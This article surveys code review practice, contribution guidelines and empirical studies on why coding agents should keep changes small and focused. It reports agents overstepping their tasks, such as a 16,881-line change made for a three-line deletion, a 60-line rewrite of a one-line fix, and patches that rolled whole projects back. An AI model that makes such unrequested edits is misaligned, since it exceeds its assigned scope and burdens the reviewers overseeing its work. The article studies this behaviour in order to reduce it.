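# Teaching coding agents to keep changes small and reviewable, using the records of human code review

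## How code review works and why reviewers prefer small changes

In code review, programmers read a proposed change to a shared program before it becomes part of that program. Reviewers look for mistakes, and they usually also expect the change to do one thing and leave unrelated code alone. Coding agents, which use a language model to read a codebase, edit its files and run commands, do not reliably meet that expectation. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on an issue (a written bug report or request) in the project balatro-rs. The issue was a request to remove three lines of dead code, meaning code that no longer serves any function, but the agent produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files.

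Most overruns are less extreme. In another project, celestia-core, an agent was asked to raise a timeout so that a flaky test (one that passes on some runs and fails on others) would stop failing. The agent wrapped the test in defensive code. A reviewer replied that test code didn't need this and told the agent to "limit the changes to absolute minimum". The developers blocked the patch until the extra code was removed.

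### From issue to merge

The timeout fix illustrates the usual route of a change. After someone picks up the issue, the work follows the stages in GitHub's *About pull requests*, a guide to the site where much open-source work takes place. The author creates a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code untouched. They edit the files there and save the edits as commits, which are snapshots with short descriptions. Comparing the branch with the main code produces a diff, or patch, which lists the lines the change adds and removes. A new timeout value can appear there as one removed line and one added line. The author then opens a pull request, which submits the diff for review and proposes to merge it, or accept it into the project's main code.

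Automated checks build the program, run its tests and scan the code for known weaknesses while people read the diff and comment on particular lines. The author replies or revises the branch, and the reviewers look again, sometimes several times. Once the reviewers are satisfied and the required checks pass, a maintainer, who can accept or refuse changes, merges the pull request.

Projects differ in who reviews changes. At Google, every engineer reviews colleagues' work and essentially no change enters the codebase without review, while some other organisations leave review to a small group of gatekeepers. Linux kernel contributors email their patches to the maintainers of the affected part, following the conventions in *Posting patches*, part of the kernel documentation. Terms for a proposed change also vary, and Google calls it a changelist, or CL.

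### Why one purpose per change

Harold (2024) argues for small pull requests in *In Praise of Small Pull Requests*, part of Google's *Testing on the Toilet* series of short bulletins. Harold gives the example of a pull request that does several things across 40 files and contains one reversed condition, true where it should be false. A reviewer would be much more likely to notice the error if the change contained only that condition and its test. A reviewer who knows what a change is for can check whether each line serves that purpose. When a diff has several purposes, the reviewer has to work out which lines belong to each before judging any of them.

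Chromium, the open-source browser project, advises authors to keep changes under 500 lines, including tests. Reviewers generally have to refamiliarise themselves with a change after each round of revision, and reading a large one line by line tires them. This is advice from practitioners, and how far reviewers behave this way is a question for experiments.

A narrow change is also easier to undo, because version control reverts a whole commit by default. If a commit contains both a faulty fix and a useful clean-up, reverting it removes both unless someone separates them by hand, possibly while users are waiting.

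Small changes also make it easier to find the cause of bugs that surface long after they were introduced. Git, the version control system underneath GitHub, has a command called `git bisect` for this search. The user names an old commit at which the program worked and a later one at which it fails. Git selects a commit roughly halfway between them, the user tests it and marks it good or bad, and Git discards the commits that this result rules out. These steps repeat until one commit is left. In an example from Git's own guide, a search between two releases of the Linux kernel, 10,928 commits remain after the first selection, and about 14 more steps are enough to find the one that caused the bug. The programmer must then find the bug within that commit, which is quick if it contains a few lines but much harder if it contains 16,881, because `git bisect` cannot narrow the search any further.

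Two rules in the Linux kernel documentation follow from the way bisection works. Every patch in a series should leave a kernel that builds and runs, because bisection may test any of them. Contributors should also avoid adding unused code that only the last patch enables, because bisection will then identify that patch as the source of a bug that is elsewhere.

Finally, other people are editing the same program at the same time. When two changes alter the same lines, they create a merge conflict, which somebody has to resolve because the version control system can't. Small pull requests run into fewer merge conflicts, and Harold adds that those conflicts are easier to resolve. Refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, is often involved. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work by Mahmoudi and colleagues, who found refactoring in 22% of merge conflicts and found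 those conflicts more complex than the rest.

Frequent small pull requests work only if reviewers respond quickly, as Harold concedes; otherwise developers are stuck waiting. GitHub partly addresses this with stacked pull requests, which are chains of small changes. Each change builds on the one before, but people can review and merge it independently. Developers can also split changes too finely. According to the Linux kernel documentation, one kernel developer posted the edits to a single file as 500 separate patches, which was poorly received.

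### Too large, tangled, over-edited

When a reviewer complains that a change is too big, the complaint may be about any of three faults, and they have different cures.

Size is the easiest problem to recognise. Google's *Small CLs* gives a rule of thumb that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 lines is usually too large, but a 200-line change that might be fine in one file would be too large if spread across 50. Reviewers at Google may reject a change for its size alone. A large change can still be focused, since changing the type of one argument in a widely used method may require edits to dozens of files. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* tells contributors to keep a single change in one patch even when it affects many files. When a large change does need to be split, contributors can submit a series of smaller changes that together do the same work.

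A tangled change mixes edits that serve different purposes, and it can be short. The kernel developers give the example of a patch that fixes a critical security bug, rearranges a few data structures and reformats the code. They warn that there is a good chance people will pass over the patch and the fix will be lost. Splitting the patch by purpose lets a maintainer accept one part and decline another. An unrelated edit included in such a patch is called a drive-by change, and anyone can make one, including a long-time maintainer. A drive-by contributor is an outsider who submits once and leaves, and that submission may be a narrow fix with no drive-by changes.

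What counts as a tangled change is partly a matter of taste. Google wants the renaming of a class kept apart from a bug fix in that class, but allows a small clean-up, such as a better name for a local variable, in the same change. People often mix refactoring into other work. Tian and colleagues compared patches for 128 Java issues, none of which was mainly a request for refactoring, and found refactoring in 36.72% of the human patches and 21.43% of the agent patches. The agents ran on models from 2025 and earlier, so the figure for current models may differ. These percentages also don't reflect the most extreme cases. Before counting, the researchers excluded two agent patches that had rolled an entire project back to an older version, one altering 476 files and the other 111.

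Over-editing means fixing a bug correctly but changing more code than the fix requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives the example of an off-by-one error that could be fixed by changing a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, data type conversions, handling for missing values and a resampling step. The change is acceptable by the usual standards, since it is under Google's 100 lines, stays inside one function and can truthfully be described as a bug fix. The extra code should be deleted rather than split into a separate change, because nobody asked for it. Measuring over-editing requires knowing how small the fix could have been. Excess edit distance is therefore the size of the model's edit minus the size of the known minimal one.

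Scope is the set of edits that a task asks for or requires. Scope discipline means making only those edits and raising anything else separately. A disciplined change can still be very large, because a task may require many edits. Google expects the tests for a new behaviour to arrive in the same change as the behaviour, and changing a method's signature brings every caller of that method into scope. The balatro-rs change was too large and served more than one purpose, because the task needed only three deletions and the change added thousands of lines of restructuring.

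### Why passing tests do not reveal the fault

A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. The diff doesn't affect the outcome, so two versions of a function that return the same results on those inputs get the same mark, even if one takes much more work to review. Even a perfect set of tests can't detect a successful refactoring, because refactoring by definition leaves behaviour unchanged.

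The one-line repair for the off-by-one bug and GPT-5.4's 60-line insertion both pass all five of the task's tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 leading models, five times each. The models that passed every time would tie in a ranking based on tests, but their median patches ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines.

Tests also cover only part of what a program does, so a large rewrite can alter behaviour and still pass. The same researchers labelled 530 repairs that passed their tests but differed greatly from the minimal edit. In 34.7% of them, the model had changed the function's outputs, its side effects or the way it modified its data. A reviewer might catch these changes if the diff is short enough to read carefully.

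Automated checks catch some of the damage. Among the Java patches that Tian and colleagues analysed, those with tangled refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling, after adjusting for task difficulty, model and patch size. Tangled refactoring had no statistically significant association with whether a patch passed the tests and resolved the issue. So the build may catch a botched refactoring but let through one that is competent and unwanted.

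*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines whether maintainers would accept agent-written patches that pass automated tests. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests without being told who or what had written the code. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues with an automated grader that runs tests on each patch. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the grader. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already accepted.

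The whole gap should not be attributed to excess scope, whose share is unknown because METR did not count it separately. METR sorted the refusals into failures of core functionality, breakage of other code, and poor code quality, which includes verbose code and departures from project standards. The agents also had one attempt each, with no chance to revise after comments as a human author would, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study does show that maintainers refuse a good deal of code for reasons that test scores don't measure.

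### From review records to training data

If training rewards only passing tests, the one-line repair and the 60-line rewrite receive the same reward. Teaching an agent to prefer the shorter one requires another signal, and Zhu and colleagues tried all three common ways of supplying it.

In supervised fine-tuning, trainers show a model example tasks with answers and adjust it to make those answers more likely. The examples here were buggy programs, each paired with its smallest repair. The method doesn't separate the features of an answer that matter from those that don't, so the model can pick up bad habits from the examples along with good ones.

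A preference pair is two answers to the same task, one marked as better. Training moves the model towards the better answer and away from the other. The researchers had a model write eight repairs for each broken program, threw out those that failed the tests, and paired the smallest remaining edit with the largest, marking the smallest as better.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts rather than learning from example answers. A scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here the model made 16 attempts per program, and the score depended on whether the repair passed and how far it exceeded the minimal edit.

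All of these methods relied on knowing the minimal repair, which was available because the researchers had planted the bugs themselves. Real projects don't come with a known minimal repair, but they do have years of review history, and parts of it resemble the data these methods need. A merged pull request could serve as an example answer. A reviewer's request to remove an unrelated edit, together with the versions before and after, is much like a preference pair. A maintainer's decision to accept or reject a change could contribute to a score.

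The resemblance may be misleading. Maintainers reject changes for many reasons, which they do not always state. Merged code often contains unrelated changes too. Tian and colleagues cite a study by Herbold and colleagues in which only about half the code in bug-fixing commits contributed to the fix, and they suspect that agents learned to mix unrelated changes from such commits. It is therefore unclear which of these human records could teach an agent to keep changes small, and how well.

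## What contribution guidelines say about scope, and what they leave out

Contribution guidelines, a project's written rules for submitting changes, are the only human record that maintainers wrote as instructions. Many open-source projects keep them in a file called CONTRIBUTING, which an agent can read. Developers at Google and on the Linux kernel and LLVM (a widely used set of tools for building compilers) all ask for narrow changes in their guidelines. They disagree about how narrow a change should be and what an author should do about small faults noticed while fixing a larger one.

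### What four projects ask for

The Linux kernel developers' rule is "Solve only one problem per patch." According to their documentation, a description that starts to get long is a sign that the author should split the patch. A bug fix and a speed improvement to the same driver (the code that operates a device) belong in separate patches, and so do a change to an interface and a new driver that uses it. Changes are separated this way because reviewers have to understand and verify each patch, which should be justifiable on its own. The kernel developers set no limit on lines, and they mention a 5,000-line feature alongside a one-line fix, but they limit authors to posting about 15 patches at once.

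Under the kernel's contribution guidelines, keeping changes separate takes priority over the style guide. Kernel code normally has to follow the project's formatting conventions, but an author who moves code from one file to another should leave it unchanged and make any corrections in a different patch. Reviewers can then see what really changed, and tools can follow the code's history across the move.

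Google's guide asks for "one self-contained change" and offers rough figures: 100 lines is usually reasonable, and 1,000 is usually too large. It leaves the actual limit to the reviewer and warns authors that a change they find manageable may overwhelm a reviewer who lacks context. It advises authors who are in doubt to make the change smaller, since reviewers rarely complain that a change is too small. If a change seems likely to be large, the author should first consider whether a separate refactoring would simplify it. If not, they should get the reviewers' consent before sending it. Refactoring usually goes in its own change, although small clean-ups such as renaming a local variable can accompany other work. Chromium's *cl tips* also recommends keeping refactoring separate.

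LLVM's developer policy has the most demanding wording. Contributors who build something large in steps should keep each step "as small as possible", though the policy sets no numerical limit. Small steps give the author a logical order of work, simplify review and attract fewer objections. Clean-up that the large change depends on can often go in first as independent work. Contributors should also try to keep formatting changes separate from changes in behaviour, and ideally make the formatting changes first. The main exception to review is that developers with commit access (permission to add changes to the main code themselves) may commit an obvious minor fix without waiting for a reviewer. Everyone else's patches go through review. Under LLVM's code-review policy, reviewers may ask for a patch to be split, or accept it on condition that the author follows it with another.

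The maintainers of Ruby on Rails, a framework for building web applications, generally refuse purely cosmetic changes, such as whitespace fixes, that add nothing substantial to the program's stability, functionality or testability. The rule goes back at least to June 2012, when *move the info about cosmetic changes to a diff location* (Dev, 2012) moved it to a new place in the contributors' guide. The maintainers don't refuse changes for being small, and they count single-character contributions among those that have improved the framework. The contributing file links to an old pull request comment for the reasons behind the cosmetic rule, so an agent that reads only the file won't see them.

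Under the 2012 guide, contributors should also update the documentation, examples and guides that their change affects, and include tests that fail without the change. A Rails patch that touches only the faulty line can therefore be too small.

### Rules for AI contributions

LLVM's rules for AI-assisted work date from January 2026, when Kleckner (2026) closed the pull request that proposed them, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. In the commit message, LLVM's developers explained that they had seen more nuisance contributions made with language models over 2025.

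LLVM's policy lets contributors use any tool, but they must read everything it produces before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without a human's approval. Under the policy's "golden rule", a contribution must be worth more to the project than the time reviewers must spend on it. LLVM's developers call a contribution that fails this test extractive, and they advise its author to make it smaller, simpler or more useful. They say value and review time are "impossible to weigh objectively", and they leave the decision to the maintainers.

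This test is different from requiring each patch to have one purpose. An agent that opens a separate pull request for each of many tiny spelling corrections would satisfy the kernel's rule but fail LLVM's. A narrow patch can also be unwelcome because of the task it addresses. LLVM forbids using AI tools on issues labelled "good first issue", which maintainers set aside for newcomers to learn from.

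Many other projects now have rules of this kind. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the contributor documentation of 12 established Python projects and found rules on AI-assisted contributions in 11.

### Leaving code cleaner than one found it

Programmers also learn the opposite habit, which is to leave code cleaner than they found it. Robert C. Martin popularised this as the boy scout rule in the book *Clean Code*. The practical reason is that someone fixing a bug has just worked out how that piece of code works. If they leave the clean-up for a separate task, the next person has to understand the code all over again before tidying it, and the clean-up may never happen.

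A developer writing on the blog Public Object (2023) considers refactoring good and often necessary, and says difficult changes, such as splitting a database table, tend to call for it. But the developer also makes mistakes while refactoring, and finds it stressful to work out why a large pull request changed the program's behaviour. The developer prefers changes under 100 lines, not counting tests.

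Most of the maintainers behind these guidelines also want the clean-up done, but in a separate patch. Gaynor's *Shrinking your code review* advises a programmer who starts a fix, finds the code messy and cleans it up in the same change to split the clean-up out. This takes extra work because each pull request has to stand alone, so the author may need to write code or tests that make sense only until the second one is merged. LLVM and Google suggest submitting preparatory work first. If the clean-up goes first, the fix applies to simpler code and has a shorter diff.

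Splitting formatting changes into their own patch doesn't help much at Rails, because the maintainers refuse patches that contain only formatting. LLVM is less strict, and asks developers to avoid formatting-only commits except in code they are about to change. In either project, an author should probably leave ugly but working code alone if they have no other plans for the file.

Other developers have found it hard to define which clean-ups are worthwhile. In 2014, the developers of Blender, a 3D graphics program, discussed a rule against minor clean-ups in the mailing-list thread *Pickly details (policy on triling whitespace)*. One objected that an earlier wording, "minimal changes", was "really vague", and pointed to a commit that was minimal but still somewhat useful.

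### Three discoveries during one bug fix

Suppose an author is fixing a function that reads dates from a file and gets the month wrong. They notice a misspelled local variable, `recieved`, a second copy of a helper function in another file, and an unrelated bug that crashes the program when the file is empty. Fixing everything in one change might take 40 lines, well under any of the size limits, and would improve the code.

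None of the four projects discusses this exact case, so the table applies their general rules to it.

| Project | Misspelled variable | Duplicated function | Second bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Own patch; the rule on separating changes has no exception for small clean-ups | Own patch, or two if the code has to move before the author edits it | Own patch |
| Google | May stay in the bug fix | Usually its own change, at the reviewer's discretion | Own change, with its own test |
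| LLVM | Own change, which a developer with commit access may commit without approval | Own change, before the fix if the fix depends on it | Own change, with its own test |
| Ruby on Rails | Generally refused if sent alone; the rule doesn't cover a correction inside a real fix | Acceptable if it adds something substantial to stability, functionality or testability | Outside the cosmetic rule; needs a test that fails without the fix |

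The second bug is the easiest case, because all the guidelines are most naturally read as calling for a separate fix. The misspelling is the most trivial of the three discoveries, but the guidelines differ most on how to handle it. An agent that learned Google's habit of correcting a variable name as part of another change would break the kernel's rule, and one that learned to send the correction separately would waste the Rails maintainers' time.

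The answers also depend on facts about the code. If the helper function is what gets the month wrong, both copies contain the bug, and correcting only one would leave the program half-fixed. Under the kernel's rule, the same correction in two files is a single logical change and belongs in one patch. An author could also merge the copies first and then correct the one that remains, which makes two patches. Either way, the duplicate has become part of the task, and the guidelines don't explain how to recognise this. The crash could also become part of the task if the original issue had asked for a file reader that copes with bad input.

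LLVM's reviewers would have to review each of the four separate pull requests, and the one that corrects `recieved` may not be worth their time. Under LLVM's golden rule, someone using an agent could reasonably send the fix for the month, report the crash in the issue tracker and leave the spelling alone.

### Whether projects follow their own guidelines

Elazhary, Storey and colleagues (2019), in *Do as I Do, Not as I Say*, compared contribution guidelines with actual practice in very active GitHub projects that run automated builds and tests. They sorted the statements in 72 projects' guidelines by topic, then recorded four weeks of activity in the 53 projects whose data they could obtain. About 68% of those 53 projects diverged significantly from the process their guidelines described.

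The most striking gap involved pull requests. About two thirds of the projects told contributors to submit them, but in 52 of the 53, developers also committed code straight to the main branch, and these direct commits averaged 93% of the total. That figure may be too high, because the researchers matched commits to pull requests using references that developers had left, so a reviewed commit without a reference would be counted as direct. Developers with commit access may also think the pull request rules are meant for outsiders.

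Elazhary and colleagues studied workflow, not whether projects enforce their rules on scope. They mention size among the criteria they found in guidelines, but they don't report how many projects included it or check whether merged changes complied. The best evidence on enforcement is indirect. Tian and colleagues found that more than a third of human patches contained refactoring, which suggests that reviewers often accept changes that break the one-purpose rule, although some of that refactoring may have been minor enough for Google to allow.

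Elazhary and colleagues found that guidelines concentrate on matters a tool could check. Code style came up in 72% of guidelines and tests in 53%. The researchers argue that this space would be better used for the core team's unwritten knowledge, which newcomers can't easily get elsewhere.

Contribution guidelines still had gaps seven years later. Zheng, Zhou and Tan (2026), in *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short*, cite earlier work in which 52% of projects lacked guidance in at least three of six areas, which include choosing a task and submitting changes. They also had graduate students rate the existing guidelines of 20 projects on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.0 for correctness but only about 2.5 for completeness. The sample is small, and the students judged the files without trying to contribute.

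Zheng and colleagues were building a system that rewrites such files, and they needed another source for what reviewers expect. The system collects the comments on each project's 50 most recent pull requests and uses a language model to identify recurring expectations. They found this especially helpful for the rules on review and merging, where project documents often give little explicit guidance.

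### What an agent can learn from guidelines

An agent can learn the basic rule from a guideline, and from a well-written one it can also learn the reason. The reason is more useful because it also applies to cases the guideline doesn't list. For example, the kernel documentation does not mention sorting functions into alphabetical order while moving them to another file. But an agent that knows moved code should stay unaltered so that reviewers can see the real differences can work out that sorting belongs in another patch. Projects could give reasons more often. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found that 74.0% of the directives in context files, the standing instructions that projects write for agents, came without a reason.

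Knowing the reason doesn't tell an agent how large a change can be, and the published figures disagree. A 600-line change, half of it tests, exceeds both Chromium's limit of 500 lines, which includes tests, and Public Object's limit of 100, which excludes them. At Google, it falls in the wide range between usually reasonable and usually too large, where the reviewer decides. The kernel and LLVM developers give no line count. Training an agent to stay under a fixed number of lines would therefore restrict its changes too much for some projects and too little for others.

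The differences between projects go well beyond size. Dang and colleagues turned the documentation of their 12 projects into 823 rules that a program can check, and only 12 of those rules, or 1.5%, had a similar rule in another project. That figure overstates how much the projects differ, because the researchers measured similarity by shared words and two projects can word the same rule differently. But some rules do conflict. Django's developers require an issue number in the commit message, and Flask's prohibit one. An agent therefore has to look up such rules in each project, because what it learned from other projects in training may mislead it.

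How these researchers selected rules also suggests why guidelines are a poor source of automatic scores for scope. They began with 1,759 rules and removed more than half, keeping only those that were mandatory, left visible evidence and could be judged without relying on opinion. "As small as possible" would presumably have been removed, as would Google's allowance for small clean-ups, which is a permission with no stated limit. Agents broke 43.1% of the applicable rules that remained, so even clear wording doesn't guarantee compliance.

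The guidelines also leave some decisions to people's judgement. Google's developers and reviewers decide when a refactoring is too big to include in a fix, and LLVM's maintainers decide when a patch is worth reading. An agent could read both documents and still not know which refactorings these people consider too big or which patches they consider worth reading. It could learn that only from the changes they have accepted, sent back or refused.

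## How reviewers treat unrelated edits and large changes

Maintainers accept many changes that their guidelines discourage. Developers often mix purposes in their own commits, and reviewers rarely record size as the reason for rejecting a patch. Yet developers say they want small, separate changes, though the main experiment on splitting changes didn't show that it helps reviewers catch more bugs. An agent trained on what reviewers say would probably make smaller, more focused changes than one trained on what they accept.

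### How often people mix changes

Herzig and Zeller made an early attempt to count tangled changes in 2013, using at least 50 months of history from five Java projects. According to *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020), Herzig and Zeller examined 3,047 bug-fixing commits by hand and could not tell whether 2,498 of them were tangled. Of the other 549, 298 (54%) were tangled. That share may not hold for the rest, because commits that an outsider can classify are probably simpler than average. They estimated that at least 15% of bug-fixing commits are tangled, although their confirmed cases make up about 10% of the commits they examined.

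Later studies found roughly similar rates. Nguyen and colleagues found mixed purposes in 22% of 1,296 bug-fixing commits, and Tao and Kim found them in about 17% of 453 commits. These researchers defined mixed commits differently, for example in whether they counted an unrelated documentation change.

Herbold and colleagues recruited dozens of researchers and practitioners to label 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 commits, which fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Four people labelled each line separately, and a label counted only if at least three agreed.

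By that standard, 25.1% of the changed lines helped fix the bug. Another 39.6% changed tests and 14.0% changed documentation. Guidelines such as Google's and Rails's call for much of that work.

In production code, which excludes tests and examples, 49.2% of the changed lines contributed to the fix. This is presumably the basis for the claim, repeated by Tian and colleagues, that only about half the code in such commits contributes to the fix. Most of the other half was documentation, such as comments (about 22% of the changed lines), or whitespace (7%), rather than unrelated work. Lines that the labellers agreed were refactoring or unrelated improvements made up only 4.3%.

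Whitespace changes are harder to judge. In 46.9% of the commits, whitespace changed in the production code. This would annoy a kernel or Rails maintainer if the author was only reformatting, but it is part of the fix when the author indents a few lines to wrap them in a new condition.

The most useful figure on scope is Herbold and colleagues' estimate that 12% to 35% of bugs had a fix that came with refactoring or an unrelated improvement in production code. The range is wide because the labellers disagreed about many lines. The lower figure is the share if every disputed line was part of the fix, and the upper figure is the share if all of them were unrelated.

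The labellers reached no consensus on 8.9% of all lines and 14.3% of those in production code. Herbold and colleagues estimated that accidental mislabelling could explain only a fraction of these disputes. Most were about whether a line belonged to the fix, restructured the code or improved something unrelated, which is the same decision an agent faces when it considers an extra edit. Of the 35 labellers who answered a survey, 55% said they had been unsure about 11% to 20% of lines. The researchers also used a tool to mark likely refactorings in advance, but the labellers agreed that 21.6% of the lines it marked were part of the bug fix.

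The labellers were working from old commits, and the people who wrote the code might have agreed more often. In *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes*, Dias, Bacchelli and colleagues (2015) argue that only a commit's author, at the time of committing, can divide it properly. They say authors often don't because, by the time they are ready to share their work, they may have fixed a bug, reformatted a method and corrected a typo. Tools such as Git let them choose which lines to commit first, but if they changed a line twice, only its final version remains, so they can't commit the first edit separately.

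Dias and colleagues built a tool that recorded every edit as the developer saved it, then proposed how to group the edits into commits. Its most useful clues were the time and number of other edits between two changes, and whether both were in the same class. Seven developers used the tool for two weeks, and its success rate averaged 75%, with a median of 91%. If splitting commits is mainly a chore that a tool can take over, a history full of tangled commits doesn't show that developers approve of them.

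### Whether splitting a change helps the reviewer

Professional developers have told researchers that tangled changes are a problem and asked for tools to separate them. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues tested whether separating changes improves reviews. They recruited 28 volunteers: 12 software developers from three companies, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. They grouped the volunteers by experience and by whether they already knew the program, then randomly assigned 14 to each version of the task.

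The program was JPacman, a Java version of Pac-Man with about 3,000 lines of code. To get to know it, each participant first added three features, including a new enemy. They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files. Part of the change gave one enemy a new behavior, and the rest was a refactoring that moved a method from all the enemy classes into their shared parent class. The researchers had planted three functional bugs in the change.

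Half the participants received the whole change as one pull request, and the others received it as two, one for the new behaviour and one for the refactoring. Everyone reviewed on GitHub, when and where they chose and with no time limit, while software recorded their screens.

| Outcome | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
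| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the difference in false alarms meets that standard. A false alarm was a comment that reported a nonexistent bug. For instance, one reviewer of the mixed change complained that only one class used a certain method, when the other enemy classes used it too.

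Both groups also understood the change about equally well, judging by four questions on its purpose, and found it equally easy to follow and navigate. The reviewers with two pull requests rated the work as better structured and better separated. Some of those with the mixed version asked unprompted for it to be split, and one wrote, "Please make different commit for these two features". But splitting the change didn't measurably increase the number of bugs found.

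The sample was small, so the study could have missed a benefit. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of splitting the change runs from 0.8 fewer bugs found per reviewer to 0.4 more. Reviewers of the mixed change found 1.4 bugs on average, so a gain of about a quarter is still possible. For review time, the interval runs from about five and a half minutes faster to four minutes slower, so it is unclear whether splitting speeds up review or slows it down.

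The false-alarm result also calls for caution because it rests on seven comments, which one of the researchers classified, and the team chose not to adjust for testing several outcomes. A standard adjustment for just the three kinds of comment in the table would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, which the result would not meet.

Di Biase and colleagues were surprised that bug-finding did not improve. They suggest that reviewers may cope well enough with a single tangled change of ordinary size but might struggle when they review many changes a day. They also suggest that a project's core developers might find tangled code more jarring than newcomers do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment can't test them because it included no heavy workload and no core developers.

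They suggest that switching between pull requests explains the result for review time, since participants had to close one, open the other and reorient themselves. If so, people with two pull requests should have taken longer to find their second bug. They did, with a median of 375 seconds against 222, but only six people in each group contributed to that comparison, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

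The team considered whether people reviewing separate pull requests had found the bugs sooner and then spent the remaining time on minor points. They rejected this because both groups took about the same time to find bugs.

The researchers favor the explanation that reviewers of the separate changes spent the time they saved on reading the surrounding code. The screen recordings support this, since these reviewers more often opened related classes before commenting. That would also explain why they raised fewer false alarms. But the researchers got this idea from watching the same sessions it is supposed to explain, and the reviewers who read more found no more bugs and showed no better understanding. The idea explains the drop in false alarms better than it explains the lack of other benefits.

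The experiment may also have counted the wrong thing. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites earlier research in which most of the defects that reviewers found concerned how easy the code was to understand and change, not what it did. Participants in the JPacman experiment were told to comment only on functional problems, but they made 26 other suggestions, 19 of which came from people with separate pull requests. The difference isn't statistically significant, partly because the number varied so much from person to person, but a larger study should examine these suggestions.

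Tao and Kim ran an earlier, more preliminary experiment with students to evaluate their own method of separating changes. The students did better on review tasks when the changes were separate, and took about as long. The two experiments had different results for review quality, but neither showed that splitting changes saves reviewers time.

The research these papers cite supports the usual advice more strongly on size than on tangling. Baum and colleagues found that reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones. At Microsoft, Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful review comments fell as a change touched more files. Harold's example of one reversed condition hidden among edits to 40 files is therefore still credible. A 100-line change, mixed or not, was probably too short to test it.

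### Whether small changes are accepted more often, or faster

Developers at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, told researchers that the size of a change was among the most important influences on how long its review takes and how it ends. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022), in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, cite that study and another in which a developer said that a reviewable change has at most 250 lines. They also cite Tao and colleagues (2014), who examined what reviewers did in the patch histories of Mozilla and Eclipse, a programming environment, and could attribute only 0.3% of rejections to a patch being too large.

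That figure probably understates the influence of size. A reviewer can ask the author to split an oversized patch, and if the pieces are accepted, the patch doesn't count as rejected for its size. Reviewers might also reject a long patch because of a bug that the author would have noticed in a shorter one. Still, if size alone were a common reason for rejection, it should have turned up in more than three cases out of a thousand.

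Small patches seem more likely to be accepted. Weißgerber and colleagues (2008) studied submissions to FLAC, an audio compression program, and OpenAFS, a file system for sharing files across a network. Patches of up to 15 lines in FLAC and 24 in OpenAFS were accepted more often than average. But more than half of the FLAC patches changed only one or two lines, so the result partly compares trivial corrections with everything else. Splitting a difficult change into 15-line pieces wouldn't necessarily give each piece the same chance of being accepted.

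The same researchers could not show that small patches were merged faster, and later studies contradict one another on this. To resolve the question, Kudrjavets and colleagues analyzed 826,259 merged pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects in ten programming languages. They found a rank correlation of 0.26 between the number of lines changed and the time from opening to merging, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means every larger pull request took longer than every smaller one.

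They conclude that small changes do not merge faster, which is a stronger claim than their correlations support. Larger pull requests tended to take longer to merge in all ten languages, with correlations from 0.20 to 0.37. The tendency is weak, so size alone doesn't predict much about the wait, and other circumstances can easily outweigh it. For example, company-owned projects had larger pull requests than the rest, with a median of 43 lines against 20, but merged them sooner, in about 14 hours against 17.

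Time to merge is also a poor measure of a reviewer's effort. Participants in the JPacman experiment needed about 13 minutes for roughly 100 lines. The median pull request on GitHub changed 22 lines and took about 17 hours to merge, so most of that time was presumably spent on waiting and revision. Splitting a change might make each part easier to read but still make the author wait several times. Time to merge also excludes changes that projects rejected, since those were never merged.

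These figures do show what reviewers are used to. Three quarters of the pull requests changed at most 101 lines, and 90% changed at most 381. Kudrjavets and colleagues collected earlier studies that found medians of 24 lines at Google, 32 for Linux and 78 for Chrome, but 263 at Lucent. They couldn't tell whether authors keep changes small because of the guidelines or because most jobs are small. Either way, the 60 lines that GPT-5.4 inserted to fix an off-by-one error would be larger than most whole pull requests in these projects.

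The popular advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time comes from a study of code review at Cisco. It would hardly affect these changes, because at least nine in ten are already under 400 lines. Such a limit can catch an agent's very large rewrites, but it would miss nearly all ordinary over-editing.

Studies also find that larger pull requests from agents are less likely to be merged. According to Farrag, *The Dose Makes the Agent* (Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) found this for every agent it studied. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that the relationship held after allowing for which agent wrote the code and how much reviewers engaged with it.

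The difference in size between merged and unmerged agent pull requests is modest, however. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, measured it using Cliff's delta. In a randomly chosen pair of one unmerged and one merged pull request, the chance that the unmerged one had more changed lines was 17 percentage points higher than the chance that it had fewer. For the number of files, the gap was 10 points. By the thresholds that di Biase and colleagues used in their own analysis, the first effect is small and the second negligible.

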